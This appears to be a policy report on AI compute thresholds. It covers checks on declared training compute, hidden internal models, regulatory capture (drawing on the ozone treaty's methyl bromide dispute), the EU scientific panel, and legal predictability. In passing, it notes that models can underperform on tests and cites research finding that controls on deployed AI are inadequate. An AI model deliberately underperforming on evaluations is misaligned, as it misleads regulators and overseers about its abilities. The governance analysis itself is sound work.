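A company with a strong unreleased model can also keep a capability line low by staying silent about it. But once the model is on sale, customers and competitors can test it, so the company cannot hide the model's abilities for long or exaggerate them much. The company also has a reason to publish high scores, because it wants buyers.

Companies just behind the leader escape the law if the leader's score is higher or their own is lower, so they will want the regulator to use the leader's highest score and to test their own models in the simplest set-up. Models can also underperform on tests, so a low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability.

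A regulator that chooses a capability measure should run the tests itself and ask questions when a developer advertises much better results than the official ones.

### Checking the compute that developers declare

The simplest way to check a compute figure is to require two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the parameters and training data. Honest estimates normally agree within a factor of two. Suppose a developer declares 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, but according to its records it ran 20,000 H100 chips for 60 days. Even at 20 percent of full speed, those chips would have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

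Erben and colleagues would treat a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. That seems too lenient, since the fourfold discrepancy in this example is enough to hide a model clearly above the threshold. A regulator could reasonably start asking questions at a threefold discrepancy.

This check requires only the developer's cooperation, and the EU already has most of the legal powers for it. The AI Act requires developers to document training compute, training time and energy use, and the AI Office can request the documents. But a developer that falsified both estimates consistently would pass. Electricity records could provide a third estimate, and power at large sites is already metered.

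Cloud providers can give regulators evidence that doesn't come from the developer. For billing, they already record how many chips each customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected. These records put an upper limit on the size of a training run, though the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. Software can help distinguish training from other work. Ansari cites a classifier that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested such tools against customers who disguise their work.

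Regulators could also require cloud providers to verify their large customers' identities, as banks do to prevent money laundering. This would help find undeclared training runs. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, included such a requirement for foreign customers of American providers. The EU's legal authority to require the same is unclear, and about three-quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe. Customers can also split a run among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. These checks add little when the developer owns the data centre or belongs to the same company as the cloud provider.

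A register of large computing clusters would cover those developers, though it would only show which of them could have trained a large model. Owners would have to report their clusters, and regulators could check the figures against chip makers' reports of large sales. Biden's order set the reporting level for clusters at 10^20 operations a second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100 chips. That is too high for the EU's purposes, because a cluster a tenth as large, running at 40 percent of full speed, would pass 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

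Researchers without any legal powers have begun to estimate the world's AI computing capacity. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate for all the AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their total peak speed on 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Such totals put an upper bound on how much training the world can have done, but they don't show which company did it. When Epoch AI checked its model against one real system, the chips delivered about half the predicted output.

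A regulator can also compare a model's test results with its declared compute. Since more training compute usually brings better performance, a model that does unusually well for its declared compute deserves a closer look. The regulator needs no cooperation beyond ordinary access to the model, and it could start today with public test results.

The comparison would raise many false alarms, though. GPT-5's reported training compute would have looked too low beside GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI had probably just trained it more efficiently. Extra computation at the time of use also makes the comparison less reliable. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts or reasons for longer. A regulator could use the method to choose which developers to question, but not to prove that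 one of them lied. It also doesn't work at all for unreleased models.

### Finding models that a company keeps to itself

A regulator could not have relied on any of these checks to learn about the model behind OpenAI's manuscripts, or how far ahead it was. A register could have shown that OpenAI had enough chips, but that was already widely known.

Protecting whistleblowers can help expose a hidden training run, a falsified record or a model that a developer uses only internally, since only one person who knows has to come forward. The AI Act already extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues leave open whether that is enough, and recommend protected reporting channels. Protection should also cover staff at cloud providers, who may notice a large run that its developer has not declared. But tips are unpredictable, so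 regulators can't rely on them to provide a figure for the frontier every quarter.

Evaluators who worked inside the company, with access to training records and unfinished models, could report both the compute and the capabilities of its strongest model, released or not. The company would have to let them in and show them everything. Existing arrangements are weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers, who have no legal duty to take part. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report relied partly on the company's own monitoring. None of the AI laws discussed so far places an outside evaluator permanently inside a developer.

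Evaluators could also lose their independence if the company paid them or could ask them to leave. A regulator should probably choose them and rotate them among companies. Evaluators would learn valuable secrets, so they would need strict confidentiality rules, with an exception for reporting to the regulator.

The remaining remedy is to make legal duties begin before release. Article 52 of the AI Act partly does this by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest notice three to four weeks before training, a fuller report when training ends, and another when the model is final. A regulator would then hear about most large models months before the public did.

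The rules are less clear when a company uses a model internally and doesn't sell it. Ansari's *Beyond Training* cites a legal analysis that finds the AI Act applies to internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail what the duties require. OpenAI described its mathematical work as an evaluation of the model, which sounds like research, but it also published hundreds of results for other people to use, which looks more like putting the model to work. California's law avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on release.

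A duty that covers internal use still depends on the company to disclose that the model exists. It works best alongside evaluators or protected whistleblowers, who make concealment riskier.

With these measures, a regulator could probably estimate the compute frontier in its own jurisdiction to within a factor of two or three, if the law required exact figures and the regulator had the staff to check them. That is accurate enough for a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest runs. At 4.5-fold annual growth, a twofold error equals about five and a half months of progress. The regulator would know less about the capability frontier, especially while a company was still learning what its newest model could do.

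### Rival states

A national regulator can fine a company for a false report and send inspectors to its data centres. Under a treaty, the government responsible for inspecting a developer may itself have something to hide, for instance because it owns the developer or depends on it for military work. An employee who reported a secret training run to a foreign inspector could go to prison for espionage, so whistleblower protection would do little unless the state honoured it.

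Ansari finds that the tools best suited to checking a treaty are the least developed. Cloud records and rough measurements of power use are available now. But a state can withhold its records, and power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a large climate simulation. Nobody has published figures on how often such measurements would produce false alarms. Satellites may detect a big data centre by its heat, but they cannot show what its chips are doing.

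Chips that count their own operations would provide better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a determined state could probably tamper with them. One proposal would add 10,000 small security circuits to each chip, using less than 1 percent of its transistors, but no working version exists yet. Ansari argues that such hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can tell that someone has tampered with it, which is roughly the standard that nuclear inspectors apply.

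Evidence from how models are used is no substitute. Ansari's later paper examines twenty ways to monitor or control AI systems in use and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself.

The lower the limit, the smaller the clusters inspectors would have to monitor. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of full speed would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about a month. Ten chips running at the same speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in that time.

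States also have stronger reasons than companies to mislead each other about the frontier. A government might hide its best model to preserve a military advantage, or exaggerate it to impress an enemy. If a treaty's line depended on the largest training run in the world, either deception would change every other party's obligations. Rival states would do better with a stated limit that they can adjust within an agreed range. Inspectors would then only need to check whether a training run had exceeded a known number, not find out how advanced the most secretive member had become.

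## Can expert bodies be trusted to move the line?

Even a regulator with good measurements of the frontier has to decide what they mean for the threshold, and most proposals give much of that work to experts. Critics worry about capture, in which companies steer a public body's decisions towards their own interests. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as an outcome that is bad for the public and that industry influence helped to bring about.

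Evidence that a company lobbied for a higher threshold and got one does not prove that the public lost. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's line to 10^26 FLOP partly so that a small office could concentrate on the most advanced models. A company with a model at 5 × 10^25 would want the same change because its model would then fall below the line. Whether the public loses depends on the line's purpose, which legislators have often left unspecified. An official who wants to single out the leading models would consider the increase an overdue update, while one who wants to catch every model with a dangerous skill would consider it a concession.

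### What would show that experts had lost their independence

Lobbying leaves the most records. Meeting registers and written submissions show who asked for what, and they are strong evidence of influence when a regulator grants a company's request and can't explain why. For example, a panel might recommend a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP when a company about to train a model on 8 × 10^25 has asked for a higher one. The regulator might then choose 9 × 10^25, which would exempt the company's model, without giving a reason.

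Lobbyists may also push for a lower line. A large developer might favour one that burdens smaller rivals, although *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely sought such protection in recent decades. It also predicts pressure from outside the industry, for example from lawyers, media companies and the education and healthcare sectors, whose economic interests AI may threaten. Some of these groups might want a line low enough to slow AI down generally.

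Companies also have influence over a regulator that needs their data and access to their models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. A company can hand over only reassuring results if it wants a higher line, or publicise an alarming capability and call for a lower line to make trouble for a rival. An auditor could check how much of the evidence behind a decision came from companies, and whether independent tests later contradicted that evidence.

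Officials may go easy on a company they hope to work for. Employment records show who moved and when, but not why they made the decisions they did in office. Where officials make many similar decisions, as in patent offices, researchers can compare those who later joined the industry with those who stayed. A regulator might change a compute threshold only once a year, too rarely for that comparison. Officials recruited from industry can also be stricter with it, since some people leave a company because they think it is careless.

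Shared assumptions are the hardest problem to detect because they can arise without any improper motive. If the same few people write the studies, sit on the panels and review each other's work, they may all overlook the same thing. Heim, for example, co-wrote both the 2024 estimate that later training adds little compute and the 2025 study that revised it. Overlapping authorship and funding would be a warning sign, but forecasts that repeatedly erred in the same direction would be better evidence. Such errors could leave the line either too high or too low.

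### The ozone treaty's technical panels

The Montreal Protocol has the best-documented record of experts advising governments on a moving limit. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports on whether industry can do without a chemical, with help from committees on particular chemicals and uses. Governments draw on this advice when they vote on adjustments and when a country asks for an exemption.

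Many of these experts have worked for the industries concerned. Gareau (2010) writes in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* that industry supplied most members of the expert panels on CFCs. According to a 2003 history by Edward Parson that Gareau quotes, the organisers had excluded CFC producers in 1989 because they expected obstruction, but met none after letting the producers in. Engineers who worked with CFCs every day were well placed to judge which substitutes would work, and the panels usually get much of the credit for the speed of the phase-out.

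Parson called the ozone regime an impressive model of how a regime can adapt to changing conditions. Canan and Reichman, in a 2002 book that Gareau also cites, saw its mix of governments, scientists, companies and campaigners as a model for handling later problems such as climate change. Gareau accepts that the treaty achieved a great deal but gives more weight to financial incentives. The largest CFC producers accepted controls once profitable replacements were on the way, so their experts had little reason to obstruct a phase-out.

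### The dispute over methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting, in the United States mainly for strawberries and tomatoes. The ozone parties began to control it in 1992. This time the technical committee included producers from the start, and these producers had no substitute to sell. According to Parson's history, manufacturers and many users fought for a finding that no alternatives existed, then attacked the committee's 1994 report.

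The committee's estimates varied widely. In 1995 most members thought producers could halve output by 2001, but some thought they could stop completely and others thought they could cut only a few percent. Governments agreed that year to cut output by a quarter by 2001. In 1997 they moved the end of ordinary use in developed countries to 2005, and industry complained that the committee's newer, more optimistic estimate reflected political pressure from the US government, so both sides accused the committee of bias.

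The harder fight was over exemptions after 2005. A country wanting to keep using CFCs had to show that the use was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, its government only had to find that going without the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption". The committee reported in 2003 that strawberry and tomato growers had workable alternatives for all their uses. The United States still sought large exemptions, and Gareau notes that it relied on economic studies the California Strawberry Commission had helped fund.

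The parties failed to agree in November 2003 and held a special meeting in Montreal the following March. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004) reports that a co-chair of the committee said it gave governments the "benefit of the doubt" when it could not verify their claims. At the same meeting, the strawberry commission asked for a change to its proposed exemption. The committee seemed to support the request, then said after a European objection that delegates had misunderstood.

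Governments approved 13,256 tonnes of exempt methyl bromide use for 2005, shared among 11 countries. The United States could produce or import up to 7,659 tonnes, more than all the others together. By 2009 it held over 90 percent of the world's exemptions, according to Gareau. The technical panel was still evaluating requests for methyl bromide in 2024 (TEAP 2024).

Gareau concludes that private interests and powerful states influence the outcome when the science is uncertain and a ban offers them no profit. The record supports him on the incentives, but it is less clear that producers captured the committee. Even with producers among its members, the committee reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95 percent of uses. Governments had chosen the loose test for exemptions, and the committee lacked the means to check what governments told it. Industry structure also differed, since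 a few chemical companies had controlled CFCs, whereas many vocal farmers supported methyl bromide.

Two chemicals are too few to isolate the effect of who sat on the committee, but the cases suggest that industry experts are most useful when their employers can profit from the proposed change. If so, AI developers' experts would be less useful in setting a compute threshold, because most developers have no substitute product that would make a stricter threshold profitable. Companies that sell safety tests might gain from a lower threshold, but they would then have their own financial interest in the outcome.

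### The EU's scientific panel

Under the AI Act, a standing scientific panel of outside experts advises the Commission, which appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Among other tasks, the panel advises on which general-purpose models the Act should treat as posing systemic risk. The Commission does not have to follow the panel's advice when it changes the compute threshold.

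*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The European Commission picks members through an open call. They serve renewable two-year terms, and no more than three may come from any one European country. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Members may not work for an AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests and those of close relatives, and the declarations are public.

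These rules deal reasonably well with people on a company's payroll, but they do not prevent someone from joining the panel straight from an AI company or leaving the panel to work for one. Somebody must also judge whether a contract "could affect" independence. That judgement matters for specialists in testing models, whose organisations may work with developers to get access to their models. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has raised the wider problem in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*.

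The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. An alert needs votes from a majority of members, currently 31. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to ask for information, evaluate the model or take other measures. It can also close the alert, and the regulation does not require it to publish its reasons. The panel can also request information from a company if a third of its members support the request, but the AI Office can refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate.

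The panel is more independent of companies than of the Commission. The Commission appoints the chair, after a recommendation from the members, and the AI Office helps run the secretariat. Members are paid for tasks the AI Office requests, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, which are the work most likely to embarrass the office.

The panel also started late. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the European Commission would rely on the panel's alerts for the year before full enforcement powers began in August 2026. The panel had no members for the first ten months of that year. It has been more active since. The Commission called a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

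### A small pool of advisers

The panel's sixty members may hold a narrower range of opinion than their number suggests, because the field is small. Five are current or former members of a single research centre, according to the University of Cambridge. The panel also includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal for a capability-based line, and Yoshua Bengio, who backed a revision of the compute threshold in 2025.

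None of this suggests misconduct, and a panel without such people would know less. But if the panel endorses a method that one of its members helped to design, the Commission should not count that as a second independent opinion. The panel's members share many colleagues and have read the same papers, so their unanimous advice is weaker evidence than it looks.

The advice on the threshold came from a separate group, an international pool of outside experts that the Joint Research Centre ran between September 2024 and June 2025. The experts wrote six studies, including those by Erben and colleagues and by Hobbhahn and colleagues. They worked closely with the AI Office, which presumably made the studies more practical but also gave the office a chance to shape advice about its own workload.

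### The AI Office's capacity

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's new powers began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, or roughly one staff member per model, although developers will not sell all of them in Europe. If the line covered only the 15 or so models closest to the frontier, the unit would have more than two staff members per model.

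A regulator this small has a reason to raise the threshold even if nobody lobbies it. It may also depend on developers to explain their models, and it can lose much of its knowledge if a few people leave for better-paid jobs. MLex reported in July 2025 that the experts who helped draft the code of practice wanted the office to expand its staff dramatically as well as raise the threshold. A regulator that raises the threshold before it hires enough people may never learn whether the newly exempt models were dangerous.

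### Industry access to codes and standards

A company that can't move the threshold may try to reduce the duties that apply above it. The EU leaves much of the detail of these duties to the code of practice and to technical standards. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), say that industry took part in drafting the code, and that successive drafts diluted it until its protections for human rights became optional. They also cite investigations that found technology companies had an outsized role in setting standards.

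Companies know how their systems work, and a voluntary code achieves little if none of them will sign it. But these points justify asking companies for evidence and comments more than letting them help draft the code. Independent experts did at least help draft the chapters on severe risks.

Birhane and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 ways of influencing regulation and recorded 249 instances. The most common involved shaping public debate and evading or stretching existing law. They don't try to measure how much capture has occurred, and couldn't from news reports, because journalists write about scandals more often than about regulators who ignore lobbyists.

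In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with experts, mostly Americans in government, universities and think tanks. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, each interviewee saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most.

| Form of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
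|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status of industry experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly feared that regulation would be too weak or never arrive. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One said companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising its compute thresholds. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who, according to Wei and colleagues, became involved with the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption that would have helped it.

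A former congressional staffer warned that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know the figures far better than their critics do. A British think-tank expert added that this can turn a political question in which many groups have a stake into a purely technical one. That could easily happen with thresholds, for example in an argument about how to count training compute. The interviews are now dated, since neither the United States, the United Kingdom nor the EU was then enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Several interviewees expected more movement between government and industry once such rules put real money at stake, and a new round of interviews could test that.

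### Independence from governments

A body can be independent of companies and still answer to a government with its own interests. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry, and its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Department of Commerce. Both have technical staff and can test models before release, but British access depends on the developers' consent, and the US government told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. An expert who disagreed with a minister about the threshold probably could not say so publicly.

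The United Nations' scientific panel on AI is more independent of any single government. Under the General Assembly's resolution of August 2025, the Secretary-General proposes 40 experts and the Assembly appoints them to serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The EU's panel limits how many members share a nationality but not an affiliation, and three of its current members come from the same Cambridge centre. However, the UN panel summarises existing research and cannot compel a company to show it a model. For a treaty body that revises a compute limit, the UN's membership rules would work best alongside inspectors who have a legal right of access.

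### Which safeguards would help

Neither the European Commission nor the US Department of Commerce has changed its compute threshold, so the evidence on safeguards has to come mainly from other fields.

Published reasons help outsiders distinguish expert advice from political decisions. Because the methyl bromide committee reported its majority and minority views in 1995, anyone could see that governments had chosen a slower schedule than most of its members thought feasible. But publication did not change the schedule, just as critical audits did not reverse the American limits on supercomputer exports. The EU regulation requires the panel's opinions to be public, apart from confidential material, but has no provision for dissents. If the panel splits 31 to 29 over a threshold, Parliament should know the minority's views.

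Disclosure rules need similar care. In 2004 members of the methyl bromide committee already had to disclose their interests, and anyone with a financial or professional stake in an exemption had to leave the discussion, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. But the co-chairs kept the forms, and the dispute happened anyway. The committee now publishes its members' declarations in UNEP's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members*. Critics can check public forms for undeclared ties, but not for shared assumptions. To find those, a regulator could ask specialists from another field, such as nuclear safety or insurance, to look for weaknesses in the panel's reasoning before it decides.

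After the dispute, the parties to the ozone treaty considered further reforms. A draft decision in UNEP's *Status of discussions on the issues before the ad hoc working group* (2004) would have required the committee to state its standard assumptions and have governments approve them every year. It also asked for members with first-hand experience of replacing methyl bromide. The committee had to cite evidence when it proposed to cut or refuse an exemption but not when it recommended one in full, which favoured the applicants. A rule for AI should require equally good evidence for raising the threshold, lowering it or leaving it alone.

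In-house testing would do more than disclosure to reduce dependence on companies. The committee's "benefit of the doubt" shows what can happen when experts can't check a claim. Under the 2004 draft, it was to mark such requests "unable to assess" instead. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule and refuse to base a higher threshold on test results its own staff couldn't reproduce. Trying to reproduce them would require considerably more than 36 people, as well as computing power and salaries that can compete with industry's.

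Funding can bias a regulator too. A legislature can punish an unpopular decision by cutting a public budget. Fees avoid this, but if the regulator collects a fee for every model above the line, it earns more by keeping the line low. A fixed budget gives the regulator a reason to raise the line, since a higher line means less work for the same money. A levy on large AI companies would avoid both problems if it did not depend on how many models the law covers. Legislators could set its total for several years at a time.

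Limits on the size of a change make lobbying less rewarding. If a regulator may raise the threshold no more than threefold a year, a company that wants to move it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP has to win three years in a row, and its opponents have time to respond. The parties to the Montreal Protocol used a limit of this kind in 2004, when they capped new production of methyl bromide for exempt uses at 30 percent of each country's 1991 level. The limit was generous, but the national caps still added up to 12,153 tonnes, about 1,100 less than the uses the parties had approved, and growers had to take the rest from existing stocks. A limit on size also slows legitimate corrections, so the law would need an exception for emergencies.

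Limiting the direction in which experts can move the line is riskier. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, which would not restrain an official who was too obliging to companies. For a ban on dangerous training runs, it makes more sense to let experts tighten the line but not relax it.

Finally, legislators can separate the people who advise from those who decide. The ozone treaty did this, with mixed results. Governments could override the advisory committee, and everyone could see when they did. But in 2004 they adopted almost all of its recommendations unchanged, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin warned that countries might respond by moving their political fights into the committee. Separation works better if the advisers state their position publicly before the decision is made. The EU's panel could publish a range of defensible thresholds before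 the Commission drafts a delegated act, and the Commission could explain any threshold outside that range. Parliament and the Council could then compare the Commission's threshold with the panel's range during their three months of scrutiny.

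## How much predictability does a moving line cost?

Even a fully independent expert body can treat a developer unfairly if it changes the threshold during a training run. Under a fair rule, people can find out what is required before they act, they aren't punished for what they did before the rule took effect, and any penalty is tied to terms clear enough to apply.

In Europe these demands are a legal right whenever a state punishes someone. The European Court of Human Rights explains in its guide to Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights that published law must have defined the offence and the penalty before the person acted. The person must also have been able to foresee the consequences, with a lawyer's help if necessary. The court accepts grey areas at the edges of a definition if the law is clear in the large majority of cases, and it expects professionals to take special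 care. In one case it found that a supermarket manager, with proper advice, should have realised that he risked prosecution for selling medicinal products unlawfully. The court would be unlikely to treat an AI company with a legal department more leniently.

The right also covers some administrative fines, such as one for market manipulation. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Convention does not bind the EU's institutions directly, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains an equivalent rule, and a court might well treat a fine of that size as a penalty. So even a reporting duty needs a reasonably clear line if breaching it can lead to a heavy fine.

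Criminal bans have to meet a stricter standard because prison is among the most serious penalties a state can impose. Uncertainty also does more harm under a ban. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that an uncertain definition leads some companies to comply when they don't need to and others to break the law by accident. A developer unsure whether it has to report can report anyway and lose a little time on paperwork, but one unsure whether a ban applies has to give up the training run or risk prosecution.

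A change in June cannot criminalize what a developer did in March, but it can restrict what the developer does from June onwards. A half-finished training run doesn't fit clearly into either case. German courts, for example, almost never allow a new burden on a completed matter, but they usually allow one on a matter still in progress unless people had good reason to rely on the old rule.

### The Kalkar reactor

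A legal standard can move with technology and contain no number, and still be clear enough. The best-known authority is the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), which concerned a new type of nuclear reactor. Regulators could license a nuclear plant only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The statute did not list the precautions, so operators had to do more as scientists learned more. The owner of a nearby farm challenged the reactor's first building permit, and an administrative court thought parliament should have set more specific criteria.

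The Constitutional Court disagreed. Parliament had to decide for itself whether to permit nuclear power, because the decision affected citizens so deeply, but it had done that. How precise the remaining rules had to be depended on their subject, and technical safety changes constantly. The court thought rigid rules, even if they could be written, would hold back both technology and protection. It described the open wording as a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". It accepted some legal uncertainty, at least where the alternative was an impractical rule or no rule at all.

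The court also compared three phrases that legislators use to keep up with technology. If a law refers to "generally recognized technical rules", officials only have to find out what most practising engineers think, which is fairly easy but lags behind new developments. "State of the art" does not require general acceptance, so it is more current but harder to establish. "Existing scientific knowledge" goes further still. The AI Act's general definition, which refers to the most advanced models, resembles the second phrase, while its 10^25 FLOP presumption is easier to apply than any of the three.

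The decision limited officials' discretion. The more serious the possible harm, the less likely it had to be for a licence to be granted. According to the German environment ministry's *Constitution and laws*, the decision allowed a licence only if experts could practically rule out danger to life, health and property.

Kalkar is weaker support for AI thresholds that move than it might seem. A nuclear operator needed a licence before building, so officials had to tell it what the current state of science required, whereas most AI developers have to work out for themselves whether a law covers them. The open standard also gave the reactor's neighbours more protection as knowledge improved. A frontier-relative threshold can reduce protection by exempting a dangerous model once competitors overtake it.

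Even a licensed operator could not be sure of its position for long. According to Quimbee's *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case*, the Kalkar reactor had met every licensing requirement to date when the state's technology minister ordered a new assessment of its safety plans after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The reactor never went into operation.

### Beef labels and prison

The same court, the BVerfG, was much stricter in a criminal case, *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Blankettstrafvorschrift des Rindfleischetikettierungsgesetzes* (2016). A local court had fined a Berlin kebab manufacturer €25,000 for leaving 60 kilograms of fresh beef unlabelled and mislabelling another 106. The Constitutional Court struck down the offence. The statute set a penalty of up to a year in prison for breaking EU rules on beef labels, but left a ministry to specify by regulation which breaches were crimes.

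The manufacturer could have looked up the ministry's regulation, which identified the relevant EU articles precisely, but the court objected that parliament had not decided for itself what was criminal. A ministry may fill in the details of an offence, but people must be able to foresee from the statute what the state might punish them for. Heavier penalties require a more precise statute.

The decision also deals with laws that refer to outside rules. Parliament can safely adopt another text as it stood on the day of the vote, which lawyers call a static reference. A dynamic reference also adopts later changes to the text, so parliament may be letting somebody else decide the content of its law. The German constitution allows this only within limits. The European Court of Human Rights also accepts offences that refer to other texts, but those texts may not extend the offence beyond what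 the criminal provision sets out. Carefully drafted offences of this kind can survive, and the BVerfG later upheld a similar one in food law.

A German statute that threatened prison for training above "the threshold set by the ministry" would probably fail in court. It would have a better chance if it banned runs above 10^24 FLOP, explained why, and let the ministry lower the threshold, but not below 10^23. A ban tied to the largest run in a private research group's database would be especially doubtful, because the group could change the scope of a crime by correcting an entry. Judging by Kalkar, courts would let a threshold move far more if it triggered a reporting duty.

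### A training run that starts in March

Suppose a developer commits its chips on 1 March to a five-month training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is 10^26, so the law doesn't cover the run. By that date the developer knows fairly well how much compute the run will use. Erben and colleagues describe small-scale experiments two to six weeks before training that make the estimate more reliable, and a final commitment of resources in the last two weeks, when the developer can be confident in the estimate.

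The line changes on 15 June. If the run uses compute at a steady pace, it will have used about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP by then, which would have cost about $39 million at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024.

If the line is fixed in statute, only the legislature can change it. Suppose it lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^25, and the amendment took as long as the EU's Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have been public since early October, so the developer would have known in March that the change was possible, but not whether it would pass. In most years the legislature would not change the threshold, and the developer would have no obligations.

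A formula that halved the threshold every June would produce the same figure, but the developer could have calculated it on the day the law passed, and then prepared for the new duties or trained a smaller model. If the formula used a rate that officials measured every year, the developer could have predicted the threshold only roughly.

A regulator following the EU's procedure would normally have published a draft by mid-February and adopted the new figure by mid-March. The developer could have read the draft before committing its chips to the run, but the final figure might have differed. If it had started the run in January, it would have had no warning. A government that sets the threshold by decree could give even less notice than the EU's procedure does.

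The developer has the same obligations in all three cases. Under a rule like the AI Act's, it has two weeks from 15 June to notify the regulator, and must then test the model and meet the other duties. Nobody can fine it for failing to notify in March. Its training run passed 5 × 10^25 about ten days before that figure became law, which hardly matters for a reporting duty. Under a ban, though, the developer would have to stop with nearly a third of the training left, and might lose most of the money it had spent.

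A frontier-relative line measured by compute usually rises instead. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run so far, which used 10^27 FLOP. If a competitor finishes a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP in June, the threshold doubles to 2 × 10^26, and a developer below the old threshold still has no duties. The record cannot shrink, so the threshold falls only if somebody corrects an inflated figure. A late rise is the more likely problem. A developer that planned a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, expecting its competitor to finish first, would face the full duties if the competitor fell behind schedule.

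If the frontier is measured by capability, a developer doesn't know in March how good its own model will be or which model will lead in August. The lead changes about every seven weeks.

Even if the wording of a human-baseline line stayed the same for years, a developer would still not know whether it applied to its model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that developers cannot readily predict what a frontier model will be able to do, and may not know even after they have built it. Suppose the law covers models that can complete tasks that take a professional 16 hours. In June the regulator times more people and finds that tasks it had listed at 11 hours take 16. The law now covers any model that can do those tasks. The developer will find out whether its own model can do them when it tests the finished version, probably in August.

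| Kind of line | Notice before 15 June | Largest possible surprise | Who can resolve doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in statute | About eight months, at the omnibus's pace | Any figure the legislature votes for | The developer, by arithmetic |
| Formula with a stated rate | Since the law passed | None, unless the legislature changes the formula | The developer, by arithmetic |
| Delegated to a regulator | About four months under the EU's procedure | Any figure that fits the law's purpose, perhaps a change of more than tenfold | The developer for the current figure, the regulator for the next |
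| Frontier-relative, by compute | None | A rise that comes late, or a fall after a correction | A regulator that has competitors' figures |
| Frontier-relative, by capability | None | Full duties for a model its developer expected to be exempt | A regulator that tests both models |
| Human baseline | Years for the wording, none for the result | Full duties for a model its developer expected to be exempt | Testers, and in the end a court |

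Even a fixed line leaves some uncertainty, because honest estimates of the compute used in the same run can differ by a factor of two. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^25 therefore can't be entirely sure that it is below a line at 10^26. Erben and colleagues suggest that the law could allow a margin of error, which would help under any of the compute-based lines.

### Advance warning and transition rules

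Training runs typically last two to six months, so Erben and colleagues want regulators to warn developers in advance. At each twice-yearly review, the regulator would publish a projected range for future thresholds, based on the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be projected to reach 4 to 5 × 10^26 after one year and 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^27 after two. The projections would not be binding, but regulators would avoid surprising developers in the middle of a project except in extraordinary circumstances.

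This is a good idea, but ranges this narrow would make the threshold seem more predictable than it is. They account for uncertainty about how fast training runs will grow, but not for the possibility that the regulator finds a dangerous model and leaves the threshold alone or lowers it. The regulator should publish a wider range and state what evidence would move the threshold outside it. The law could also require the regulator to stay within the range for the next six months, except in an emergency, so that developers could rely on it.

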